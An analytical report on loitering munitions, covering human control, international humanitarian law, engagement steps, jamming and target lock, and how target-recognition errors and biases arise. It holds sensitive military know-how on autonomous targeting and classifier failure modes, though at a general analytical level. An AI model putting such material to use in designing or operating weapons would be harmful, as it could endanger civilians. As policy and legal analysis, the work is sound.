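# Human control and the risk of unlawful or discriminatory strikes by loitering munitions

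## Loitering munitions, human control and the kinds of unlawful strike

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can wait over an area, find a target and destroy itself in hitting it. Some people call it a kamikaze or suicide drone. The first loitering munitions date from the 1980s and early 1990s and were built to attack radar stations. One example, the Harpy from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), flies to an area and homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. Lighter types that infantry can carry came later, and the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine brought them to wide attention.

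The political scientists Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 types of loitering munition from open sources in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. According to their summary of that work, 14 have target profiles for people (sets of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a sign of a target), and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Bode and Watts also counted nearly 24 producing states by mid-2022, up from fewer than ten in 2017.

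Software now does part of the searching in many loitering munitions, and in a few it can complete the attack. Governments, manufacturers and campaigners mostly invoke human control in response to the resulting worry, but they disagree about what it means. States have discussed the issue for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. In November 2026, the CCW's review conference agreed on two more years of work but did not open negotiations on binding rules, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

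### Between the missile and the reusable drone

Loitering munitions overlap with both drones and missiles. The Kettering Bug of the First World War, which historians count among the first drones, delivered its explosive charge by crashing into the target, and the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) says the modern weapon "blurs the line between drone and missile". NATO defines a missile as a self-propelled munition whose course someone or something controls in flight. Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones?* points out that long-range one-way attack drones fit that definition, and most loitering munitions would too. In practice, the weapons differ in how long they can search and whether the operator can change their course late in flight.

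A homing missile has very little time or space to search for a target, whereas a loitering munition can fly for a long time before a person or software selects one. The anti-personnel types that Bode and Watts examined can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of five to 50 kilometres; IAI advertises nine hours of flight for the Harpy. The crew may therefore know at launch what kind of object the munition will hit, but not which one, where or when. However, operators of some types can wave off (abort) an attack that has already begun, and a few types can land again if they have not detonated.

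A long search weakens human control by loosening the link between the decision to launch and the eventual strike. But it also gives soldiers more time to decide what to hit, and the wave-off lets them cancel the attack at the last moment. Whether the extra time helps depends on whether someone is watching and what that person can see.

A reusable drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper fires its missiles and flies home, whereas a loitering munition has a built-in warhead and is destroyed when it detonates. Loitering munitions also tend to cost far less, though better sensors and protection against jamming can raise the price considerably. Bode and Watts estimate that the small American Switchblade 300 probably costs around $50,000, compared with an estimated $32 million for some Reaper variants and roughly $140,000 for a single Hellfire missile. Price matters for human control because forces can launch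 cheap weapons in large numbers, and an operator who has to supervise many at once can give less attention to each.

### In, on and out of the loop

Some loitering munitions are autonomous weapon systems and many are not. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those tasks. This definition is close to the one in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The draft's definition still covers a weapon if a person set the target parameters beforehand. Autonomy in this sense does not require artificial intelligence. The Harpy, for example, compares radar signals with frequency bands its crew entered before launch, and if it finds a match, it can attack without further human assessment.

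IAI's later Harop has a camera and a two-way data link. Its operator directs it to an area, picks a target on the video feed, starts the attack and can abort it. Writers on the subject usually express the contrast between two such weapons with a metaphor of a loop, and Bode and Watts set out five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| What the person does | Usual label |
|---|---|
| Deliberates about each target before starting an attack, often by looking at it | In the loop |
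| Chooses which targets to attack from a list that the system has produced | In the loop |
| Approves an attack on a target that the system has identified | On the loop |
| Has a limited time to veto an attack that the system will otherwise begin | On the loop |
| Takes no direct part after the system receives its target profiles | Out of the loop |

Not everyone uses these labels as the table does. Most manufacturers say that their loitering munitions keep a "human in the loop", by which they typically mean that an operator must authorise strikes, including strikes on targets that the system has designated. In the table, that arrangement is "on the loop".

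A more serious problem is that the label describes only the person's place in the sequence, not the conditions that would make their decision useful. One operator might watch a courtyard for ten minutes through a clear camera, while another gets four seconds of grainy video and a box around a figure, and both would press the same button. Bode and Watts argue that operators in some situations may know too little about the scene to doubt what the machine proposes, and that under stress they may trust it uncritically, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The approval is then, in Bode and Watts's phrase, "more nominal than meaningful", though what would make control meaningful is disputed.

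The labels also come largely from companies that sell the munitions. STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2, once advertised it with "both autonomous and manual modes". After a United Nations panel described it as a lethal autonomous weapon, the company responded that operators fully perform its missions. Both statements could be true, since the munition may have an autonomous mode that operators do not use.

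This criticism also calls for some caution, because Bode and Watts had to rely on open sources, many of them the manufacturers' own material, and could not verify which mode crews use in combat. Their evidence is a good reason to distrust the labels, but it does not measure how well operators control these weapons.

Negotiators in Geneva have since moved away from asking how an army says it uses a weapon. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair recounts in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Shortly before the adoption, he said for the record that the characterization of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function, according to another unofficial United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between soldiers picking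 out a particular enemy formation and soldiers naming only a category of objects and leaving the system to choose within it. A system that chooses within a category still falls within the characterization. If the chair's understanding holds, a munition with an unused autonomous mode could count as an autonomous weapon even while its crew approves every strike.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

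International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought. The Polish law student Kolasa (2025) notes in *Loitering Munitions in Light of International Humanitarian Law* that no IHL rule bans loitering munitions by name. The general rules therefore apply, and much of their treaty text is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Some states never joined the protocol, but any of its rules that are also customary law still bind them. The duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals and, as the GGE on LAWS put it in the draft, not on machines.

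**Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but this rule is hard to apply because the treaties don't list the acts that count. Someone may carry a rifle for an armed group one day and bread the next. A camera can record what the person is holding, but their legal status depends on context the camera may not capture.

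**Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For instance, a commander may not destroy one parked supply truck if he should expect the strike to kill the crowd queuing beside it. The judgement depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual outcome neither proves nor excuses a breach. The law also has no fixed measure for weighing lives against military advantage. Kolasa regards this as a general weakness of the law that grows when a machine makes part of the assessment.

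**Precautions** are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as checking that the target is what they believe it to be. For example, an operator who sees a school bus approaching the target waits for it to pass, if feasible.

The duty to check matters especially for a weapon that finds its target after launch. According to *Target Selection by Machines*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the duty applies to the specific person or object, not to a category. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check that the object under the sensor is a rocket launcher. Sari (2026), in a working paper from the University of Exeter, breaks the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterizing the target in law, and singling out the individual target. Nobody can fully meet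 the duty when the weapon is activated, because the last part cannot be done until there is an individual target.

This seems right for any munition that selects targets within a category. It does not mean that a human must perform all four parts, and Sari treats how the work is divided between operator and machine as a separate matter. But a crew that launches such a weapon and then stops watching has, intentionally or not, left some of the checking to software.

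### A deliberate attack, an indiscriminate attack and a discriminatory strike

Public debate about loitering munitions tends to treat several kinds of unlawful strike as one problem. These strikes have different causes, and a safeguard against one kind may do nothing to prevent another.

In a *deliberate attack on civilians*, the attacker makes civilians the target. For example, an operator recognises a family in a car and steers the munition into it. This can happen even when the munition works perfectly and the operator is fully in the loop.

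An *indiscriminate attack* is one that is not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A force would clearly commit such an attack if it released munitions over an inhabited town and their target profile fit almost any vehicle, even if nobody wanted civilians to die. Under Additional Protocol I, disproportionate attacks are also indiscriminate, even when the attacker has aimed at a specific military objective.

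A *discriminatory strike* is one whose victims are chosen or misidentified because of sex, age, skin colour, ethnicity, disability or a similar trait. The discrimination can be deliberate, as when someone treats an ethnic marker as a sign of the enemy. It can also be unintended, for example if recognition software mistakes men holding farm tools for armed fighters more often when they have a particular skin colour.

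A strike may fit more than one of these categories. If a commander targets civilians of one ethnic group, the strike is both deliberate and discriminatory. A weapon that cannot tell people apart may be indiscriminate without being discriminatory, since its errors fall on whoever happens to be there. An honest mistake about a single target may fit none of the three, so when a mistake breaks the law is a separate question.

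Investigators also need different evidence for each kind of strike. For a deliberate attack, they look for what the attacker knew and intended. For an indiscriminate attack, they examine how the attacker chose, aimed and limited the weapon. Unintended discrimination is harder to detect because the evidence from a single strike rarely reveals it. Detecting it requires comparing the system's error rates across groups of people, using records of many nominations (the machine's proposals that a particular person or object is a target).

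Negotiators and campaigners distinguish these problems in their documents. In its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS prohibited making civilians the object of attack and, in other paragraphs, prohibited inherently indiscriminate systems and systems whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. Later in the draft, it said only that states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible". States revised the draft before adopting the final report, so it is better evidence of how negotiators classified the problems than of what they finally accepted. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, also lists indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias as separate risks.

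The word "discriminatory" is ambiguous, however. It can refer to unequal treatment, but to discriminate can also mean to tell things apart, and lawyers have long used the word that way. Bode and Watts at one point list "discrimination, proportionality, and precautions in attack" as legal requirements. Kolasa concludes that failures of human control "may lead to discriminatory attacks" without defining the term. Most of the preceding discussion concerns failures to tell civilians from combatants, for which the article elsewhere uses "indiscriminate", although it mentions algorithmic bias in passing. Kolasa therefore most likely means a failure of distinction, but a reader could take the sentence to be about unequal treatment.

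From here on, "indiscriminate" describes attacks that fail to separate civilians from lawful targets in the way defined above, and "discriminatory" describes only strikes that single out or misidentify people because of who they are.

Several people can affect a strike by a loitering munition, including those who set the target profile, draw the search area, and may approve the target the software nominates or call off the final dive. An attentive operator might notice that a target identified as a launcher is actually a van. But an operator who sees one person at a time is unlikely to notice that the software nominates one group more often than another. Nor does the operator protect civilians from a commander who wants them killed, unless the operator is willing and able to refuse. At which points can a person still prevent each of these wrongs?

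## From launch to strike: what the machine does and what the operator does

An engagement with a loitering munition begins before launch, when someone decides what the weapon should look for and where. The steps after launch are search, detection, classification, nomination, approval and terminal guidance, which is the steering in the last part of the flight, after a person or the software has chosen a target. The sequence can be aborted at several points. Many weapons merge some of these steps, and a few skip approval.

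### The steps of an engagement

Suppose a crew is hunting a rocket launcher that keeps firing from somewhere along a wooded road. The crew has to turn its orders, a map and some intelligence about the launcher into a target profile and a search area. The profile is a set of frequencies for a radar-seeking munition, and closer to a collection of pictures for one that recognises images. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of expert opinion by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes software that compares the camera's images with examples that someone uploaded earlier. If the operator will do all the looking, the munition may need no stored profile, because the operator knows what a launcher looks like. The engineers' choice of sensor also limits the profile, since a weapon can match only what its sensor registers.

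The search area matters as much as the profile. A profile that fits any large truck might be tolerable over an empty stretch of the front but reckless over a town. Bode and Watts quote a general rule from the campaign group Article 36 that a larger area and a longer independent flight make the result harder to predict, and so reduce human control.

*Launch* commits the munition to these settings. For a weapon that needs no approval, it is the last decision a person has to make. The operator of a camera-guided munition can still redirect it in flight. The launch point can also widen the area where a strike may happen. The American company Kratos tested releasing a Switchblade from another uncrewed aircraft, and its officials claimed this extended the munition's useful range "by orders of magnitude".

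During the *search*, a person or a program decides where to point the sensors, which supply radio signals or pictures. People and software often share this work. An executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said in 2020 that the operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer, not the operator, flies the aircraft there and keeps the camera on it.

*Detection* picks out an object from the background, such as a warm shape under the trees. *Classification* labels it, for example as a rocket launcher rather than a timber lorry, which requires a much stronger inference from the same evidence. An operator can do both by eye, or software can do them by comparing the sensor readings with the target profile. *Nomination* then proposes an attack on that particular object, and may appear on a screen as only a box around the shape.

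For *approval*, the operator considers the nomination, the video and whatever the unit knows about the road, then answers yes or no. That answer covers one object at one moment. During *terminal guidance*, the software has to keep the munition on that object through the dive, following it from image to image and correcting the course. The software doesn't judge the object, so if the operator marked a lorry, a tracker that works perfectly will stay on that lorry.

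An *abort* requires new information, and the information available depends on whether a person or a sensor is watching. An operator might see a child walk up to the launcher, whereas a radar seeker can detect only that the signal has stopped.

The table compares three arrangements. In the last, an operator chooses the target, but onboard vision can finish the attack after the radio link fails.

| Step | Radar-seeking (Harpy) | Camera-guided (Harop, Switchblade 300) | Onboard vision after a lost link |
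|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and search area | Crew enters frequencies and an area | Crew sets the area; operator largely judges what counts as a target | Crew sets the area; operator largely judges what counts as a target |
| Search | Software | Operator directs the camera; software helps to fly | Operator directs the camera while the link works |
| Detection and classification | Seeker matches a signal | Operator, sometimes with recognition software | Operator, sometimes with recognition software |
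| Nomination and approval | A match can start the attack | Operator approves the strike | Operator marks the target before the link fails |
| Terminal guidance | Seeker homes on the signal | Software tracks; operator can watch | Software tracks; operator sees nothing |
| Abort | Automatic if the signal stops | Operator | No person can order it |

### A radar seeker that needs no approval

The Harpy flies to its loitering area along a preprogrammed route or by satellite navigation. When its seeker finds a matching signal, classification, nomination and the decision to attack happen in a single step. Paul Scharre, a military analyst whom Bode and Watts quote, says that the person who launches the munition decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and time, "but the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it targets".

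Much then depends on how reliably a frequency indicates a lawful target. A frequency probably identifies an air-defence radar more reliably than a person's outline would identify a combatant, but it does not show what is next to the radar. The original Harpy has no camera, so neither the crew nor the software can detect a family sheltering beside the antenna. The crew must make any judgement about proportionality before launch, when they may not yet know which radar the munition will hit.

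The munition can automatically break off its dive and return to loitering if the radar stops emitting. Because this abort is triggered by the loss of the signal, it would protect the family only by coincidence.

Later versions give the crew more to decide. In the early 2000s, IAI developed a data link that let someone designate targets remotely. According to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), the companion to their report, the Harpy NG has a seeker that detects a wider range of frequencies. If it doesn't find its designated target, it can attack a secondary one or ditch in a set area, depending on how the crew programmed it. This programming gives the crew some control, though they may do it hours before it has any effect. It is unclear whether armed forces have ever used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

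### An operator who approves each strike

Bode and Watts identify four points at which the operator of a Harop can exercise control. The operator can choose where it loiters, change its path on the way, inspect the target before approving the attack, and abort the attack if the situation on the ground changes. IAI says the operator can then attack again with the same munition. This saves money and also benefits civilians, because an operator who would lose the weapon by aborting has a reason to go through with a doubtful strike.

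The final dive is already largely automatic in this arrangement. IAI says that once the operator has picked a target, the Harop tracks it and dives. AeroVironment similarly advertises that the Switchblade follows a target the operator has designated, even if it moves, without further steering. The operator's job in the last seconds is to keep watching and to stop the attack if necessary.

The same munition can also be used with different degrees of operator control. IAI's Mini Harpy carries both a radar seeker and a camera. In one mode, it can attack an emitting radar autonomously. In another, the seeker detects the signal and cues the camera, and the operator looks at the object before approving the strike. IAI says this second mode gives operators "control up to the last moment". An investigator therefore could not tell from a photograph of a Mini Harpy on its launcher how much control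 its crew had.

These accounts come largely from the manufacturer and describe a munition with a good communications link to its operator. Three of the Harop's four points of control come after launch, and all three need a working link.

### Jamming and the lost link

In Ukraine, the link between a munition and its operator often fails. Russian jamming disrupts satellite navigation and breaks the radio channels that carry commands and video, according to *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a summary of Business Insider reporting by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. A munition that can do nothing without its operator becomes useless when the link breaks.

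One response is a function called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have it. The operator finds and selects the target, then marks it for the camera and the guidance software. The software steers the drone to follow the marked object and can keep doing so after the video or command channel drops out.

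A drone's own movements, as well as enemy action, can cut its link to the operator. The Hornet, a mid-range strike drone from the company Perennial Autonomy, communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives and sharp manoeuvres can point the antenna away from the satellites and interrupt the connection. This is a problem for human control because the operator would need the link during the dive to make a late abort.

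As early as 2020, AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, said that greater autonomy would minimise the effect of electronic countermeasures on the company's loitering munitions. According to UNIAN, Ukraine also sees autonomy as a way to make up for its smaller army by reducing the number of decisions each operator must make and perhaps letting one person run many drones.

But forces can also respond to jamming by building a better link. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard now have fibre-optic cables, up from about a fifth. The drone trails the cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. The figure covers drones in general rather than loitering munitions, and a cable must be a poor fit for a weapon that roams for hours. Satellite internet reaches further. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling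 Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, visited the crew of the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone whose operators can sit in a control room anywhere in Ukraine. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, describes Russian attack drones with mesh networks, which can pass signals to one another.

Jamming therefore gives designers a reason to use onboard guidance. They could instead make the munition break off its attack whenever the link fails, but this would waste more munitions and miss more targets. The advertised description of the Switchblade's tracking, as Bode and Watts quote it, does not cover what happens if the link fails halfway through a dive. The only difference between a camera-guided munition and one that completes the attack alone may be what it is designed to do in that situation.

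Once the link is gone, the operator can no longer see the target area, correct the course or call off the attack. If a bus stops beside the rocket launcher, nobody in the control room will know. The operator also cannot check that the software is still following the launcher and not the lorry behind it. Someone on the ground might report the mistake by radio, but the crew could not then redirect or stop the munition.

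How serious this is depends on when the link fails. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays the same Business Insider report, describes target lock as a function for the last seconds of flight. By then a person has already chosen the target and the software completes the attack, so a munition that does only this falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system used here.

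An expert whom UNN interviewed describes a different sequence, in which the operator guides the drone to the area where the target is, contact fails, and the drone then starts "searching for and identifying it independently". The software then singles out the target, even if the operator had a particular launcher in mind. In the terms Sari uses for the duty to check a target, the last part of the work has moved from the operator to the machine. The same expert cautioned that if a drone had to fly 200 kilometres on its own, an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

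ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. It argues in a 2026 paper that the risk of unintended attacks is also highest when communications are lost, because no human can recall the weapon. This argument is persuasive for a munition that keeps searching after it loses contact, but less so for one that loses contact two seconds before impact, when even an operator with a perfect picture could do little. A buyer or a court cannot tell from the term "target lock" how long before impact the software may take over.

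### What the 2023 catalogue found

Bode and Watts built their catalogue to find out how far such functions had spread by April 2023. Its 24 munitions come from companies in ten countries, including eight from Israeli firms and four from American ones, and at least 16 states had acquired one or more of them. The researchers deliberately chose munitions to cover established producers, newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had seen combat. They also included some that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow, so the 24 entries are not a count of weapons in use.

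For each munition, the researchers recorded public descriptions of how it flies, how it attacks and what the operator does. Where possible, they started with brochures and other material from manufacturers and defence ministries, then used press reports, other catalogues and social media posts. Native speakers helped with Chinese and Russian sources. Starting with the manufacturers reduces the risk of repeating battlefield rumours, but it means relying on sales material.

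All 24 munitions appeared to have at least some automated or autonomous navigation. In addition to the usual promise of a human in the loop, a majority had an advertised or reported ability to abort. At least eight seemed to have some form of target or object recognition software. References to artificial intelligence were found for only two, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2.

The last two findings overlap less than one might expect. The Kargu-2 is on both lists, but the Lancet-3 is not among the eight munitions with recognition software, and the other seven said to recognise targets have no reference to AI. There may be good technical reasons for this, since simple recognition programs need no machine learning. It could equally reflect how each company chose to market its product, and the catalogue does not contain enough information to determine which explanation is right.

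The word "autonomous" can also mislead. The Polish company WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, but someone has already selected the target, and a video tracker keeps the munition on course. The Israeli company Elbit calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous and in the same sentence says it strikes targets designated by an operator. Both descriptions sound more like target lock than like the Harpy. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Bode and Watts quote, says the autonomy that makers of loitering munitions promote often amounts to flight corrections on the way to a target that a human identified.

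Companies that advertise autonomy to buyers can also play it down before the United Nations, so readers cannot correct the catalogue by assuming that every claim is inflated. In the Harop entry, IAI stresses the human in the loop, while outside analysts describe a weapon that can home in on radar emitters without human intervention.

Bode and Watts credit 14 munitions with target profiles for people, but in their full report, 14 is the number that can carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people. Such a warhead is not evidence that a munition's software can recognise people. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) cites the same work for a much stronger claim, that at least 14 models besides the Kargu-2 have specifications suggesting that they can autonomously target individual people. Bode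 and Watts's report does not support this claim, and its list of 14 includes the Kargu-2.

Watts and Bode acknowledge most of these limits. They had not used the weapons or seen them tested, and they did not know the rules of engagement. They call the entries indicative, not definite. The catalogue is best read as a record of what makers and governments were willing to say in public by early 2023.

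It also left out Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia calls the Geran-2 in its modified form, partly because Watts and Bode doubted that it was a loitering munition. Analysts at the time said it flew to preloaded coordinates and could not hit moving targets. This family of weapons has since become more relevant.

### What forces use in 2025 and 2026

Moroziuk reports from Kyiv that Russia has added cameras to long-range attack drones. When a drone flies to fixed coordinates, the important decision comes before launch. With a live camera link, an operator can choose among buildings during the final approach, whether to avoid an apartment block or to aim at one. Better human control would reduce mistakes in this case, but it would not prevent a deliberate attack on civilians.

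A newer Russian drone, the Geran-5, reportedly navigates partly by matching camera images to find its position, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Its article, *Russia Reportedly Starts Using New Geran-5 Drone With Cruise Missile-Style Navigation*, dates the first report of the drone's use to 27 September. Image matching is a response to jammed satellite navigation. It differs from target recognition, because a drone can locate itself over a city without software that distinguishes a barracks from a school.

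Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that an onboard computing module from the American company Nvidia lets the older Lancet track targets autonomously. They rely on earlier publications, including an essay by Ukraine's former commander-in-chief. The module alone does not show whether the Lancet tracks an object that an operator has picked or searches for one without an operator, because both would need computing power.

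Ukraine's systems are easier to describe because officials and soldiers talk about them, although they have their own reasons to do so. Besides the Hornet, the reports name the LITAVR drone from F-Drones and the TFL-1, an add-on module from The Fourth Law that lets different drones keep following a target without a link. According to UNIAN, Ukraine's defence ministry says the LITAVR's terminal guidance "identifies the target" and steers the drone until impact, while HuffPost reports that it identifies the *selected* target. The difference matters because "selected" means that the software finds an object again after a person has chosen it, while UNIAN's wording could mean that the software makes the choice.

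Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop "to a large extent". Other Ukrainian statements are harder to reconcile with this. After Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when drones hidden in trucks attacked Russian air bases, Ukraine said that some of them lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. It said their warheads then activated automatically when they detected targets. This account doesn't make clear whether an operator had marked each aircraft beforehand. One of UNN's experts says that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every video of Ukrainian long-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles.

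These speakers may mean different things by "selection" or be describing different drones. The safest reading is that target lock, with a person choosing the target, is in wide use, and that some Ukrainian drones can probably do more once contact fails. How often crews let them do so is uncertain.

For Israel and the United States, the 2023 catalogue is a weak guide to current software. By January 2023, AeroVironment officials were saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". In 2026, ARI still lists Harpy-class munitions among the autonomous weapons that states have fielded for decades, and it quotes the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, calling for the adoption of AI at "wartime speed". Thomas (2026), a trade-press overview in *Strategic Intelligence*, reports that loitering munitions are having an outsized impact in the Middle East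 and Ukraine. These sources do not establish which tasks Israeli or American crews perform today and which the munition performs.

The older arrangement persists elsewhere. Taiwan planned to receive 104 Chien Hsiang munitions by 2025, according to Watts and Bode. Like the Harpy, the Chien Hsiang searches for enemy radars and may be able to attack them without direct supervision. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, said in 2021 that its autonomous technology was mostly for navigation.

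Almost everything above comes from people with an interest in the answer. Recovered weapons could provide a check, and Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, has taken apart at least some of them. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that HUR found 93 foreign-made electronic components in a version of the Geran-5 and classified it as a small cruise missile. HUR serves one side in the war, so its examination was not independent. A parts count is also better evidence about suppliers than about human control. To learn who chose the target, an investigator would need the munition's software and mission settings, the operator's video, and a record of when the link failed.

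## How target recognition goes wrong and whom its errors fall on

To recognise a rocket launcher, software calculates how closely part of an image resembles examples that its developers labelled as launchers. Someone has to decide how high this score must be before the software nominates the object as a target. That threshold affects how many lawful targets the software misses and how many civilians it nominates by mistake. The mistakes may also fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

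### From a score to a nomination

Developers train a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, on many pictures with labels such as "launcher" or "lorry". Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program so that its output matches the labels more often. When the program processes a new picture, it typically draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a score between 0 and 1.

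The software nominates an object when its score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, it nominates a shape under the trees that scores 0.74. If a branch then covers part of the shape and the score drops to 0.66, the software withdraws the nomination, even though the object, whether a launcher or a timber lorry, has not changed.

Raising the threshold makes the software nominate fewer civilians by mistake but miss more lawful targets. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured how often software for self-driving cars missed pedestrians at different thresholds. They ran eight detectors at four thresholds on images of about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. One detector, CSP, missed 12.61% of the pedestrians at a threshold of zero and 52.23% at 0.75. Another, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1.20% at zero and 10.80% at 0.75.

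The same threshold was therefore far stricter in one program than in the other. A commander who reads a score of 0.75 as a 75% chance that the identification is correct could be badly wrong, unless someone has compared the scores with actual results in similar conditions.

Whoever sets the threshold decides whether to risk more missed targets or more wrong nominations. A crew that expects the enemy launcher to fire again may want a low threshold. An army short of munitions may want a high one, because each wrong nomination could waste a weapon. A high threshold also protects civilians, but the army may stop preferring it once munitions become cheap and plentiful.

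### Why half of the nominations can be wrong

If lawful targets are rare, even a classifier that seems to perform well can get most of its nominations wrong. In an invented example, a munition's sensor sees 1,000 people, 20 of them lawful targets. The software detects 95% of the lawful targets, so it nominates 19 of them. It also wrongly nominates 2% of the other 980 people (its false alarm rate), or 19.6 on average. Only 19 of the 38.6 nominations, or 49%, are right.

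The general formula is:

**share of nominations that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Here *p* is the share of lawful targets among everyone in the sensor's view (the base rate), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. In the example, the result, which engineers call precision, is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0196), or about 0.49.

People can easily mistake a 2% false alarm rate for a 2% chance that a given nomination is wrong. Overall accuracy can also mislead. The software in the example classifies 97.9% of the 1,000 people correctly, but a program that never nominated anyone would classify 98% correctly.

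The next table shows what might happen if the crew moved the threshold. The rates are again invented.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Lawful targets missed | People nominated by mistake | Nominations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 0.2 | 98 | 17% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 1 | 19.6 | 49% |
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 4 | 4.9 | 77% |

At the high threshold, nearly a quarter of the nominations are still wrong, and the munition misses four of the 20 lawful targets. To get nine in ten nominations right while still detecting 95% of lawful targets, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.2%.

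The base rate, meaning the share of people in the search area who are lawful targets, matters just as much. If 200 of the 1,000 people were lawful targets, 92% of the nominations would be right at the middle threshold. If only one were, fewer than 5% would be right. The same software at the same settings could therefore be fairly precise over a trench line but mostly wrong over a market town. The crew also sets the base rate when it chooses the search area.

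The example also counts each person once, whereas a loitering munition may pass over the same street many times. If every pass carried an independent 2% risk, a civilian who stayed there for ten passes would have an 18% chance of being wrongly nominated at least once. The passes are not fully independent, because whatever confused the software the first time may still be there. Even so, a false alarm rate means little unless the tester states whether it applies to one image, one pass or a whole flight.

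An operator who checks the nominations rather than simply trusting the machine can remove some of the mistakes. The 49% figure applies to the nominations that reach the operator, or to what the munition attacks if no operator has to approve.

### Unfamiliar places, poor images and decoys

The rates in such a calculation come from tests, and they can change when the munition is used somewhere else. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a self-driving car that performs better in London because its developers trained it on data from there. A classifier trained to recognise lorries on European roads may likewise do worse where lorries have different bodies and loads.

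Target recognition software can also misidentify buildings. In February 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) invited 15 experts to discuss several hypothetical weapons (*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, SIPRI, 2025). Some were loitering munitions that recognised weapons stores or temporary command centres by shape, layout, architectural style and building materials. The experts warned that the software could misidentify buildings if its developers overlooked regional variations. They considered the command centres the harder case because such a building is a lawful target only while the enemy uses it as a command centre, and the software would have to infer that use partly from people's movements around it.

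Darkness also makes recognition less reliable. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that pedestrian detectors missed an average of 17% of men by day and 33% at night.

Thermal cameras work without light but introduce other errors. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) tested software for detecting people in aerial thermal images. Hot rocks, warm patches of ground and reflective branches triggered false detections. The software missed people who were under vegetation, close to hot rocks or too hard to distinguish from a warm background. A human viewer could tell the false detections from real people, which supports having an operator look at each nomination. But the viewer also missed some of the people, so an operator would not have known they were there.

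Decoys are a different problem because someone has made them to match the target profile. The software may work as intended and still nominate a dummy launcher. If the dummy stands in an empty field, the attacker loses only a munition. Civilians are at greater risk when the attacker responds to disguise. If an armed group starts carrying launchers under the tarpaulins of ordinary lorries, the attacker may widen the profile to include covered lorries, and the false alarms will then fall on people who drive them for a living.

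### Facts that no image settles

Better cameras and more varied training data could reduce many of these errors, but they would help much less in determining a person's legal status. For example, fighters who surrender or are incapacitated by wounds are no longer lawful targets.

Another of SIPRI's hypothetical cases involved a loitering munition for use against people. Its developers had trained it to recognise arms held above the head and programmed it not to attack anyone who made that gesture. Several experts objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures. Surrender is also rare, so developers have few examples to train it on.

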